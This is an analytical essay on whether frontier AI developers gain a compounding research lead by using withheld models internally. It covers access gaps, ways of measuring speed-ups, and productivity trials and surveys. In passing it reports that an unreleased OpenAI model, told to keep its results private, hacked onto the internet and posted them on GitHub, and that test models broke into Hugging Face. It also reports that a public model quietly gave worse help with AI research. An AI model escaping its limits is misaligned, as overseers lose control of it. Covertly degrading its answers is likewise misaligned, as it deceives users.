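# Do withheld AI models give their developers a compounding research advantage?

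## What is the argument that withheld models widen a developer's lead?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached at the time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models and sell access to most of them. Customers usually get access weeks or months after the company has a working model. Some models go only to a few chosen partners or are never released. Meanwhile, the company's own engineers can use the model to help develop its successor.

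Some researchers and forecasters think a company's private use of a withheld model matters more than any product it could make from the model. They reason that a better model speeds up AI research, which then produces an even better model. A company with tools its rivals lack would repeat this cycle faster than they do, so its lead would compound.

### How developers build a model, and where AI helps

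Researchers start with ideas, such as a change to the neural network's structure, a better mix of data or a new training method. They test these in small experiments, each of which uses computing power ("compute"), and repeat the promising ones at larger scale. The ideas that still work go into a large training run, in which the network learns to predict an enormous body of text. The developer then trains the model to follow instructions, and after that sets it tasks such as coding problems and reinforces whatever led to success. It has become hard to say when this process ends. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story and published in April 2025, notes that developers keep updating a model after its training has supposedly finished.

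Developers can improve the next model with more compute or with algorithmic progress, which gets more capability out of the same compute. AI can help with algorithmic progress straight away, whereas more compute has to wait for chips and data centres. In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) split algorithmic research into choosing experiments and implementing them. They expect AI to take over implementation first, because developers have plenty of code to train on and can check whether a program works far more easily than whether an experiment was worth running.

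Developers have ordinary reasons for internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes weeks or months of safety testing, evaluation and further work before a possible release. Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. So even without hoarding, an access gap can open between the AI a developer can use for its own research and the AI outsiders can use at the same time. A developer that withholds a model, whether out of caution or for advantage, keeps that gap open for longer.

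### The five links

The argument from an access gap to a growing lead has five links, and each can fail.

1. The developer has better AI than outsiders. The advantage has to lie in skills that research calls for. A model that its developer holds back because it is good at breaking into computers may be only slightly better at designing experiments.
2. That AI makes the developer's research faster. It may not do so by much, if engineers write code in a tenth of the time and then wait for the same experiments to finish.
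3. The gain feeds into the next model and grows. For this to happen, extra research effort has to outrun the rising difficulty of finding new improvements. Otherwise the developer gets a boost that fades.
4. Rivals do not get the same gain soon. They have internal models of their own, and those, not the models on public sale, are what the leader's tools have to beat. Rivals can also use the leader's model once it comes out, train their own models on its outputs (distillation), pick up its methods, or steal it.
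5. The resulting lead is large enough to matter.

Someone who gives each link in the argument an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier links are true, should give the whole argument about a one in three chance. Evidence that a developer's research is speeding up is also not enough to show that its lead is widening, because a developer that doubles its pace may gain no time on a rival that has doubled its pace too.

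A developer's lead can be measured in time or in capability. Lead time is how long ago the leader had the capability the follower has now. The capability gap is the difference between their measured capabilities at a given moment. If both companies speed up equally and the follower stays six months behind, the capability gap widens even though the lead time is unchanged, because each company now makes more progress in six months.

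### Three ways to measure a speed-up

Most disputes about how much AI helps AI research come from confusing three quantities. A task speed-up is how many times faster someone finishes a given task with AI than without it. Researcher uplift is how many times more useful research a person or team produces with AI. The progress multiplier is the factor by which AI raises a developer's overall rate of capability improvement. The three can differ greatly within one company at the same time.

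Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours a week on code and 20 on everything else, such as choosing experiments, reading results and arguing with colleagues. If AI lets her write code five times as fast (a task speed-up of five), the same work takes 4 hours of coding and 20 hours of everything else. She finishes in 24 hours instead of 40, which is about 1.7 times as fast.

She will probably not go on doing the old week's work, though. Code has become cheap, so she will write more of it, and what she gains depends on how far extra code can stand in for her other work. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, gives a formula for the uplift *U* of a researcher who divides her time as well as possible:

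U = [β · g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here β is the share of her time that went on coding before AI, *g* is the factor by which AI speeds up coding, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily code can replace the other work. When σ is zero, extra code is useless without more of everything else, and her uplift stays at 1.7. Her uplift rises to about 2.2 as σ approaches one, and to 3 when σ is two. METR does not know which value fits AI research, so it tries a range.

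At σ = 2 she would spend about 33 hours of her week coding and 7 on the rest. Without AI, the same work would have taken her about 173 hours, so she could truthfully report doing it 4.3 times as fast. But the value of what she produces has only tripled, because much of the extra code is code she would never have bothered to write by hand. In a note on how people switch between tasks, METR (2026) says there is reason to expect that, in general, uplift on the old tasks is at most the uplift in value, which is at most the uplift on the new tasks. Workers who estimate how long today's tasks would have taken without AI are therefore likely to overstate the value it adds. In a survey of people who use AI at work, METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value by asking about them in different questions.

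The company's pace rises by less than her output does. Suppose all her colleagues also produce three times as much. The company still has the same chips for experiments, so its algorithmic progress might only double. If algorithms account for half of all progress, and compute, which accounts for the other half, grows at its usual rate, the company's overall progress is 1.5 times as fast. These numbers are made up, but the AI Futures Project's estimates shrink in the same way. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that coding a hundred times faster would make algorithmic progress about five times faster, and in the scenario itself, making algorithmic progress ten times faster makes total progress only about five times faster.

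The Project's "AI R&D progress multiplier" counts only algorithmic progress, so a multiplier of 1.5 means that a week with AI brings as much algorithmic progress as a week and a half without it. The multiplier also measures only the rate of progress, so a high one doesn't guarantee a large total gain. *AI 2027* gives the example of a training cost that halves every year until AI makes research a hundred times faster. The cost would then halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five or ten times before diminishing returns and hard limits stopped the decline.

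Researchers need a common scale of capability to check whether any of this shows up in the models. The one mentioned most often is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. Individual tests stop being informative once the best models get nearly everything right, but a combined score stays informative for longer. Researchers can use the scores to measure progress in points per year and the capability gap between two developers' models in points. Anthropic has its own version, the AECI, which also covers models it has not released.

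A bend in such a curve can have more than one cause. Epoch AI found strong evidence of faster progress in three of four measures, including the ECI, compared with a single straight trend from 2023 onward. Two separate trends fitted best, with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improving two to three times as fast as other models. A new kind of model can evidently produce an acceleration whether or not AI is doing the research.

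### Where the argument came from

In January 2025, most safety policies at AI companies focused on testing models before release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that possessing a powerful model, or using it internally, already creates risks: thieves may steal it, employees may misuse it, and the model itself may sabotage research. It supports this with reasoning and a comparison to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which require security long before deployment. It also warns that such models might give companies "immense amounts of power". The note contributes the premise that what happens before release matters, but it does not claim that the power would come from faster research or that a lead would compound.

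Three months later, Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, published *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which makes the economic case by treating internal deployment as a business decision. A company can sell its best model or use it to build a better one. If AI research is a "winner takes all" contest, being first to automate it is worth more than the sales, so the company has a motive to use the model internally and limit rivals' access to it. The report sets out the self-reinforcing loop explicitly and adds a separate worry about power that builds up unseen. It cites as precedent GPT-4, which OpenAI held for six months before release. This shows that a developer can keep a model to itself for that long, but not that OpenAI's research went any faster in those months. The "winner takes all" premise also assumes much of what the argument needs to prove,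 namely that rivals cannot catch up.

Apollo also confuses the yearly growth factor with the pace of progress in its numerical illustration. It starts with progress at a factor of three per year, supposes that internal AI raises this to a factor of nine, and says the pace has tripled. But nine is three times three, or two ordinary years of gains in one, so the pace has doubled. The report's own calculation also implies a doubling, since it finds that a year's gains would take six months.

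*AI 2027*, from the same month, describes a fictional timeline for this loop. Its leading company, OpenBrain, starts three to nine months ahead of its rivals. OpenBrain's model Agent-1 makes algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026. Agent-2 triples the pace in January 2027, and OpenBrain keeps it in-house, officially because it is dangerous but actually to focus on its own research. By June a successor has raised the multiplier to ten. In July, trailing American companies release models that approach what OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain's lead over them is still within the original range, at about six months, but far more progress now fits into six months. The Chinese rival steals Agent-2 but still moves at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it lacks compute.

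The forecasters drew on trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people, but the multipliers are mostly informed guesses. In a disclaimer added to the takeoff supplement in December 2025, they acknowledge substantial "intuitive judgment". Theszenario was also faster than their average expectation. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by the blogger who helped write it, suggests reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario". The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has since put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model did, in significant part because the group now expects AI to speed up research less before coding is fully automated. That revision weakens the argument, since the early, partial speed-ups are what would start the compounding.

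*The Hidden AI Frontier*, an essay by Acharya and Delaney published in AI Frontiers in August 2025, added a second loop, driven by incentives. The better a model is at research, the more its developer gains by keeping it private: "Why give competitors the same tools that could accelerate your own research?" The access gap would then widen as models improved. The evidence is suggestive at most. OpenAI was waiting months to release a model that had reached gold-medal standard in a mathematics competition, Google was generating over a quarter of its new code with AI, and METR had found that the length of software task a model could complete was doubling roughly every seven months. None of this measures a developer's pace of research, let alone its lead, and the essay's main concern is that spies or saboteurs will gain access to the hidden models. *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, a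 longer report by Acharya and Delaney on the same subject, claims that internal systems "may" be significantly ahead in areas such as AI research.

By mid-2026 people were using the argument to judge actual release decisions. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a note from the AI Futures Project, says that once a model is public, other developers can use it to automate their own research or distil its outputs, which reduces the leader's advantage. The note calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of releasing models, but still tentatively favours release, because a wide gap between internal and public AI concentrates power and leaves society unprepared. It also concedes that a developer would lose business by holding models back to keep the gap wide, so the expected gain from a "winner takes all" outcome would have to outweigh that loss. Release also may not close the gap. According to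 the note, Anthropic has begun trying to block the use of its public models for frontier AI research, which could let customers use the models while preventing rival laboratories from using them for that research.

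## How far ahead are the models that developers use internally?

A restriction of that kind puts a developer ahead of its customers even when both use the same model. An access gap can open in four ways. A time gap opens when employees start using a model weeks or months before anyone else. A capability gap is the difference between the best model inside the company and the best one on sale at the same time. A safeguards gap opens when the public version of a model refuses requests that the employees' version carries out. A quantity gap opens when one side can use more computation to run a model, for example by having a thousand copies work through the night while the other side has one copy answering questions.

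### How long outsiders wait

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but declined to release it to the public (Digital Watch, *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*). It gave access only to partners in Project Glasswing, a scheme for finding and fixing security flaws in important software. The public got its first model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, nine weeks later, on 9 June (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Counting the six weeks or more of internal use before the announcement, Anthropic's staff had a Mythos-class model at least fifteen weeks before ordinary customers did.

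In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi wrote that Mythos was the first model other than OpenAI's GPT-2 that a developer had at first withheld from the public entirely. This can only be true of models that outsiders knew about. The Indian Express reports that METR has since identified a 2022 Anthropic model that the company never released.

OpenAI has kept models to itself for similar periods. In July 2026 it disclosed that an unreleased model, told to keep its benchmark results private, had hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The disclosure came at least ten weeks after the incident, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. OpenAI must therefore have been running the model by May. Outsiders had known since May that it was good at mathematics but could not use it.

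Some internal models have no planned release, so their lead can't be measured by the time until release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes a "Model 2" that was more capable than Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, generating data and agentic work, in which a model carries out a multi-step task on its own. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Unreleased models are evidently not always important research tools, though. The *Risk Report* also describes a Model 1, roughly as capable as the Mythos models, which Anthropic did not expect to use widely even in-house.

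According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October. Outsiders catch up with an unreleased model once they can use any model that is as good, even if the developer never releases the original. Fable 5.2, a later public model, may already be as good as Model 2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a page of test results, compares Fable 5.2 with the company's earlier models and with competitors' models, but not with Models 2, 3 or 4.

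In August, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI began letting selected customers use Astra in September. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests.

### How much better the internal models are

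Model 2 scored 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on the AECI, according to thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, who reads this as about a month of progress. The conversion is simple:

months = 12 × (difference in points) ÷ (points gained per year)

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has lately risen by about 15 points a year, so 1.5 points comes to 1.2 months.

That answer is imprecise, since an error of one point either way would put it anywhere between 0.4 and 2 months. It also applies a rate from Epoch AI's index to Anthropic's index, and a point on one may not equal a point on the other. The two indexes are easy to confuse, and in April Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview to make clear which one it meant.

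The estimated lead also depends on the rate used to convert points into time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts the recent growth of Anthropic's scores at 1.9 times the earlier rate. If the earlier rate was also about 15 points a year, the new one is 28.5, and Anthropic would gain 1.5 points in only 19 days. Anthropic's own pace is the right one for estimating how long ago it had only what its customers have now, but estimating how long a slower rival will take to match Model 2 requires the rival's pace.

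By the same calculation, a fifteen-week wait equals about 4 points when the frontier gains 15 points a year, and about 8 when it gains 28.5.

A general index may also fail to measure the skills that matter here. thezvi cites a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers. Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, a much bigger difference than a month of ordinary progress would suggest. He guesses that Anthropic did not bother to give Model 2 the full range of general skills, which would have held down its index score. However, the older Mythos Preview scored 54.8% on the same test, only 8 points below Model 2. Since Mythos 5 was supposed to be better than Mythos Preview, some of these differences are probably noise, or depend on what Anthropic trained each model to do.

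Anthropic called Model 2 a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, but not a jump like the one from Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier public model, to Mythos Preview. Because that earlier jump was so large, thezvi takes the comparison as a sign that Model 2 is several releases ahead for internal purposes. That inference is too strong, because Anthropic said only that the improvement was smaller than a very large one.

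By late autumn the gap may have been wider. Axios reported on 24 November 2026, drawing on more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, that unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic were far more capable than the public ones. Business Today's summary of the report mentions an unreleased version of Claude that reportedly helped a mathematician present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and an unreleased OpenAI model that helped generate proofs for hundreds of problems. "Far more capable" is only an impression, and proofs test a different skill from AI research. Still, the report is compatible with a gap of 1.5 points in the summer, because Anthropic had trained two more models by the time it was published.

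No public figure gives the exact size of the gap. The AECI does not cover the internal OpenAI and Google models that Anthropic's models have to beat. Xataka reports that Anthropic did not run its full set of tests on Model 2 because it did not intend to release the model. In the Risk Report, Anthropic also says it is less confident in its assessment than before because its "most concrete task-based evaluations" no longer capture improvements.

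The outsiders who know most cannot publish much of what they saw. METR read a private version of the Risk Report for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It also had scores for unreleased models, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its wider assessment. Published information also goes out of date quickly. For example, the Risk Report appeared on 14 August but described the situation as of 15 July, and Anthropic had finished training Model 3 by September.

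### The same model with fewer refusals

When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it described them as "two configurations" of one model. A small number of trusted partners got Mythos 5, and everyone else got Fable 5. When a customer asks Fable 5 about certain topics, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The topics include hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

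Anthropic estimated in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The safeguards gap is therefore small for most customers, but a rival laboratory would encounter it more often because its staff would ask about blocked topics far more than most people do.

One of the restrictions applies to AI research itself. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 at first gave users worse help with building highly capable AI without notifying them. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, called this "shockingly hostile", and many developers were angry. Anthropic quickly changed the restriction. Fable 5 now either refuses such requests or passes them to a weaker model, and notifies the user in both cases.

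Rivals can probably get much of the benefit of a restricted model from its public version. Anthropic's page for Claude Mythos 5.2 lists a separate score for the unrestricted version only where the public version's safeguards interfere. It lists none for the coding tests, so the public version is presumably just as good on those. On a test of scientific research tasks, the two versions score almost the same, at 75.3% and 74.6%. Much of AI research is ordinary programming, and rivals can buy access to the public version to help with that.

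Some researchers inside the companies use versions with no guardrails. Transformer notes that evaluators often work with "helpful-only" variants. OpenAI was testing such versions in July 2026 when its models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Employees may therefore have a less restricted model than even the trusted partners do.

### How much computation insiders can use

According to Transformer, OpenAI has disclosed that it increased the share of its computing power devoted to writing internal AI code a hundredfold over six months. This is the clearest sign of a quantity gap, but it is hard to interpret without the starting figure. The share must have started at 1% or less, and could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. The figure also covers only code, and using a hundred times more computation on code does not produce a hundred times more useful code.

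Other comparisons are even rougher. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's passing, order-of-magnitude estimate that AI companies use "like 10,000x" more computation with their own models. *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, from Transformer, reports that OpenAI planned to run an automated research "intern" on about eight times as much effective compute as DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, has in total. If that is right, DeepSeek could not match the project even with an exact copy of OpenAI's model.

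Customers can narrow the gap by spending more. Anthropic's partners pay $40 per million tokens (fragments of words) that Mythos 5.2 generates, so a million dollars buys 25 billion tokens. Anthropic's own cost is only that of running the model, plus whatever it could have earned by selling the same capacity. A small company cannot match that, but a rival such as Google, which has its own models and chips, may face no gap in quantity at all.

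### Why a developer would withhold a model

Developers most often cite safety as their reason for withholding models. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview because of the harm the model could do to other people's computers, and OpenAI gave a similar reason for slowing Astra. Governments can also keep a model from outsiders. Anthropic had to suspend access to Mythos 5 under export controls and restored it for a set of US organisations only after the US government approved.

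Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 is one of the "many different exploratory versions" of models that it routinely trains and never intends to release. Xataka wrote that the company considered Model 2 too powerful for the public, but that is not the explanation Anthropic gave Axios. thezvi suggests that the model might be too specialised to sell or too dangerous, or that Anthropic might worry about speeding up its competitors. These are inferences, and nothing Anthropic has published shows which is right.

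Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI said in any of these cases that it was keeping a research tool from its rivals. But Anthropic has given a similar reason for withholding information. It told METR that it made its redactions to remove material "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said that explaining the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would make the dangers worse. A company with these concerns about describing its methods has the same motive to withhold the model that makes them work, though that doesn't prove it has acted on that motive. Safety and competitive reasons both favour withholding a model, so outsiders cannot tell from the decision alone which one settled it.

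The evidence that Anthropic feared distillation is clearer, since it built a safeguard against it into Fable 5. But Anthropic still released Fable 5, so it evidently thought the remaining risk was worth taking. The evidence that cost delayed Mythos is weaker. WaveSpeedAI's *What Is Claude Mythos?*, a blog post from a company that sells access to AI models, quotes a leaked draft that called the model "very expensive to serve". According to the post, Anthropic wanted to make Mythos much more efficient before any general release.

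### Why it would sell

Developers need money to train their next model, and their main product is access to the current one. Anthropic is also preparing to list on the stock market, and investors will want to see its revenue grow. A company that withholds its best model risks losing customers to competitors. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* counts perhaps five to seven laboratories that may end up at the frontier.

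The same article nevertheless makes a business case for withholding models. A developer with a long lead can charge a high price for its models, but one with a narrow lead, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, might do better to keep its best model and use it to build software that competitors cannot match. This motive is different from faster research but would produce the same access gap. The article considers the scenario unlikely because it would probably destroy the revenue that developers earn by selling access.

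Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has disavowed the idea of hoarding the best models. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he said in an interview that Big Technology quotes, and he called the concentration of power with AI "a terrifying thing". He gave no date for doing so. OpenAI could still use every model for months before releasing it, or release a restricted version and keep the full one. His statement is evidence against permanent hoarding, but a long enough delay could still give OpenAI a compounding advantage.

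### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked 25 researchers what companies would do with models that can contribute meaningfully to AI research. Eleven were current or former employees of frontier companies. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six said it would depend, for example on the company or on what the government did.

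The researchers who expected secrecy mostly cited competition. Keeping an advantage over rivals came up in 12 interviews, scarce compute in 10, and security or the spread of capabilities in 6. One participant suggested that $100,000 of compute might produce research worth $1 million in salaries, in which case selling that compute to customers would be a waste. Financial pressure came up in 10 interviews as a reason to expect less secrecy. One participant, a startup founder, thought people overrated the chance of secrecy because laboratories have to keep raising billions from investors who want to see growth. In three interviews, participants said secrets would get out anyway, through spies, departing employees or rivals making the same discoveries.

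These numbers show which arguments researchers find persuasive, but they don't measure how common each view is. Of the 182 people the team invited, 25 took part. The team found some participants by searching for papers on subjects such as "recursive self-improvement", and others through personal contacts and recommendations, so people who already took the idea seriously were probably overrepresented. Even in a random sample of 20 people, "half" would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 27% to 73%. The abstract gives a higher count, 17 of 25, for the looser expectation that companies or governments would increasingly keep such systems for themselves.

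The interviews took place in August and September 2025, and events since then have not fit either answer very well. Fable 5 can surely contribute to AI research in the study's broad sense, and Anthropic sells it to the public. But the company restricts the model's help with that research and has since trained stronger models for its own use. Some participants had predicted this arrangement, in which a company sells distilled or restricted versions of its models and keeps the most advanced ones for itself.

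## How much more do AI researchers and engineers get done with AI?

An access gap helps a developer's research only if the better model lets the developer's staff do noticeably more research. The best-controlled studies of how much AI helps with such work tested programmers outside the frontier companies, who used models that are now old. Anthropic and OpenAI have published newer figures about their own staff, but these are mostly counts of code or reports of what staff think AI does for them.

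### Trials with and without AI

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

The slowdown occurred with models of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet generation, so that result is now out of date. People also misjudged how AI affected their speed, which still matters because much of the later evidence consists of people's own estimates.

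METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. They took the new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Those are speed-ups of about 1.2 and 1.04 times, and neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

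METR considers even these numbers unreliable, because developers had come to dislike working without AI. Some refused to join a study that would make them do half their tasks without it, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

A study can understate how much time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks it speeds up most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI cuts the time by 10% on seven of them and by 90% on the other three, saving her 34% of her time overall. If she keeps those three out of the study, the measured saving is only 10%. One participant admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 20 hours without AI but only 2 with it.

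Other problems were less serious. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so they could not easily say how long a task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound. It also notes that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to have dropped out, which limits the error. But the developers who dropped out are the keenest users of AI, and probably the most similar to the staff of a frontier company.

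An outside re-analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), gives some idea of the size of the error. It found a 20% speed-up under assumptions chosen to favour high speed-ups, compared with 6% for the data as a whole. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) still claims that recent models cause "material acceleration". That claim goes further than the trial data alone can support, and METR bases it partly on what participants reported.

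### From more code to finished software

Studies that count what developers produce don't have to ask anyone to give up AI. A July 2026 study of 802 developers by He and colleagues found 2.09 times as many pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code, with AI. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%.

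These studies look at software releases at ordinary firms, not research results at frontier labs. But labs also have to turn code into something useful. If most of the extra code at ordinary firms never leads to a release, much of a lab's extra code may not lead to better models either.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have measured

Anthropic published figures on its own engineering in June 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's production codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders put the share above 90% including scripts and experimental code.

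These percentages measure how much of the code AI wrote, not how much more work got done. If an engineer used to write 100 lines a day and now writes 20 while Claude writes 80, the AI share is 80% but total output hasn't changed.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as they had before coding agents arrived. Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". It thinks Claude's code was somewhat worse than human code in late 2025 and had become about as good by June 2026.

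Some of the extra work is work nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a human would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic would probably never have assigned an engineer to them for that long, so the fixes were presumably worth much less to it than four years of an engineer's time.

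In one internal test, Claude has to make a piece of training code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. A year later, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. An experienced human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

The factor of 52 measures how much faster the code runs, not how much faster Claude works than a person or how much faster Anthropic does research. Engineers have already tuned the code that Anthropic uses for real training runs, so Claude is unlikely to find a similar gain there. The task also has a clear goal and an automatic score. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that current benchmarks mainly test software engineering and neglect other parts of research, such as coming up with ideas and deciding which to pursue. They also think it is unclear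 how directly good scores lead to higher productivity once people have to fit AI into real work.

OpenAI has released more data about everyday research, most of it in *Research acceleration* (2026), a post published on 6 September. In a separate post, OpenAI reports that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August, counting eight hours as a day. This measures how long the agents run rather than how much they get done. In eight hours, an agent could do work that would take a person an hour or a week.

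Researchers at OpenAI are also running more experiments. In mid-August, the number per researcher was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025 (Fortune, 2026). But the researchers also had much more compute by then, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this makes it hard to tell how much of the increase came from agents. OpenAI itself warned that the overall pace of progress "likely won't keep pace with these specific metrics" (Gear Live, 2026).

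OpenAI's agents still need help with longer work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours required at least one human intervention, and that agents rarely did high-level planning. The help could range from a one-line correction to an afternoon of fixing the agent's work, so the time researchers save could vary widely.

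The writer Ramez Naam draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the companies' data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He estimates the 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes four times out of five. For real work, he puts it at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allows for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolations from benchmarks give horizons of roughly nine and six hours respectively, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

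Naam is right that benchmark horizons badly overstate what researchers can delegate without checking. But an agent with a short 80% horizon can still save them a lot of time. Suppose a task takes a person four hours, an agent succeeds at it half the time, and briefing the agent and checking its work takes 15 minutes. Trying the agent first takes 2.25 hours on average, since the person still has to do the task half the time. That is 1.8 times as fast, on a task far beyond the agent's 80% horizon. If briefing and checking take two hours, however, the average rises to four hours and the agent saves no time.

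Checking whether a research finding is true and worthwhile takes longer than checking whether a program runs. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) tested agents on research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected the results. The study covered only two papers, and authors may judge an answer harshly if it differs from their own. The agents also worked without the guidance that OpenAI's researchers give theirs. Even so, the result fits OpenAI's observation that agents contribute much more to implementation than to planning.

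### What staff say about their own productivity

Anthropic has asked its staff several times how much AI helps them, and their estimates keep rising. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, heavy users gave a median of about 2x. In March 2026, 130 employees gave a median of 4x for Mythos Preview. By October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, employees with the strongest internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

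Taken literally, 12x means an employee now does in a month what used to take a year. METR saw these answers, which came from informal Slack polls, and treated them as very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives two of METR's reasons: staff put little effort into their answers, and a gain for one person is not the same gain for the whole company. Infobae also describes the result as "up to" 12 times, which is a weaker claim than an average of 12.

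METR had already criticised an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 Risk Report to help argue that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR objected to the sample size, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Such a mistake can matter because Anthropic's surveys for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents, so a single person was more than 5% of the sample. Surveys of this kind are still poor evidence now that the answers suggest huge gains rather than that AI is not yet dangerous.

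The 4x result drew similar doubts. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes the survey as "mostly capturing vibes", with no clear link to any particular definition of uplift. Anthropic also thinks the real figure is a bit lower, and cites METR's finding that developers overestimate their gains.

In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, run between February and April 2026, the answers depended heavily on the question. The median answer was 3x when METR asked how much faster AI made their work, but the medians ranged from 1.4x to 2x when it asked, in three different ways, how much more value they produced. Two of those three questions should have produced roughly the same number, but the answers differed noticeably, so people evidently do not have a precise figure in mind.

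The workers were not a random sample either. METR found many of them through GitHub, academic directories and its own contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. METR leans towards thinking that they gave more accurate answers because they knew about its earlier trial, but they may have overcorrected.

Seven respondents put their gain in value at ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could check the public output of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. This is a small sample, but nothing in the coverage of Anthropic's polls suggests that anyone similarly checked the employees who reported 12x.

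One attempt to test the answers against behaviour gave a more favourable result. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month, which is roughly what one would expect if the tools were very useful. METR considers this weak evidence because nobody had to pay and employers get most of the benefit of extra output.

### How a 12-fold speed-up can merely double output

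An employee may honestly report a 12x speed-up because she is thinking only of the tasks she gives to AI. Amdahl's law gives the resulting speed-up for her work as a whole.

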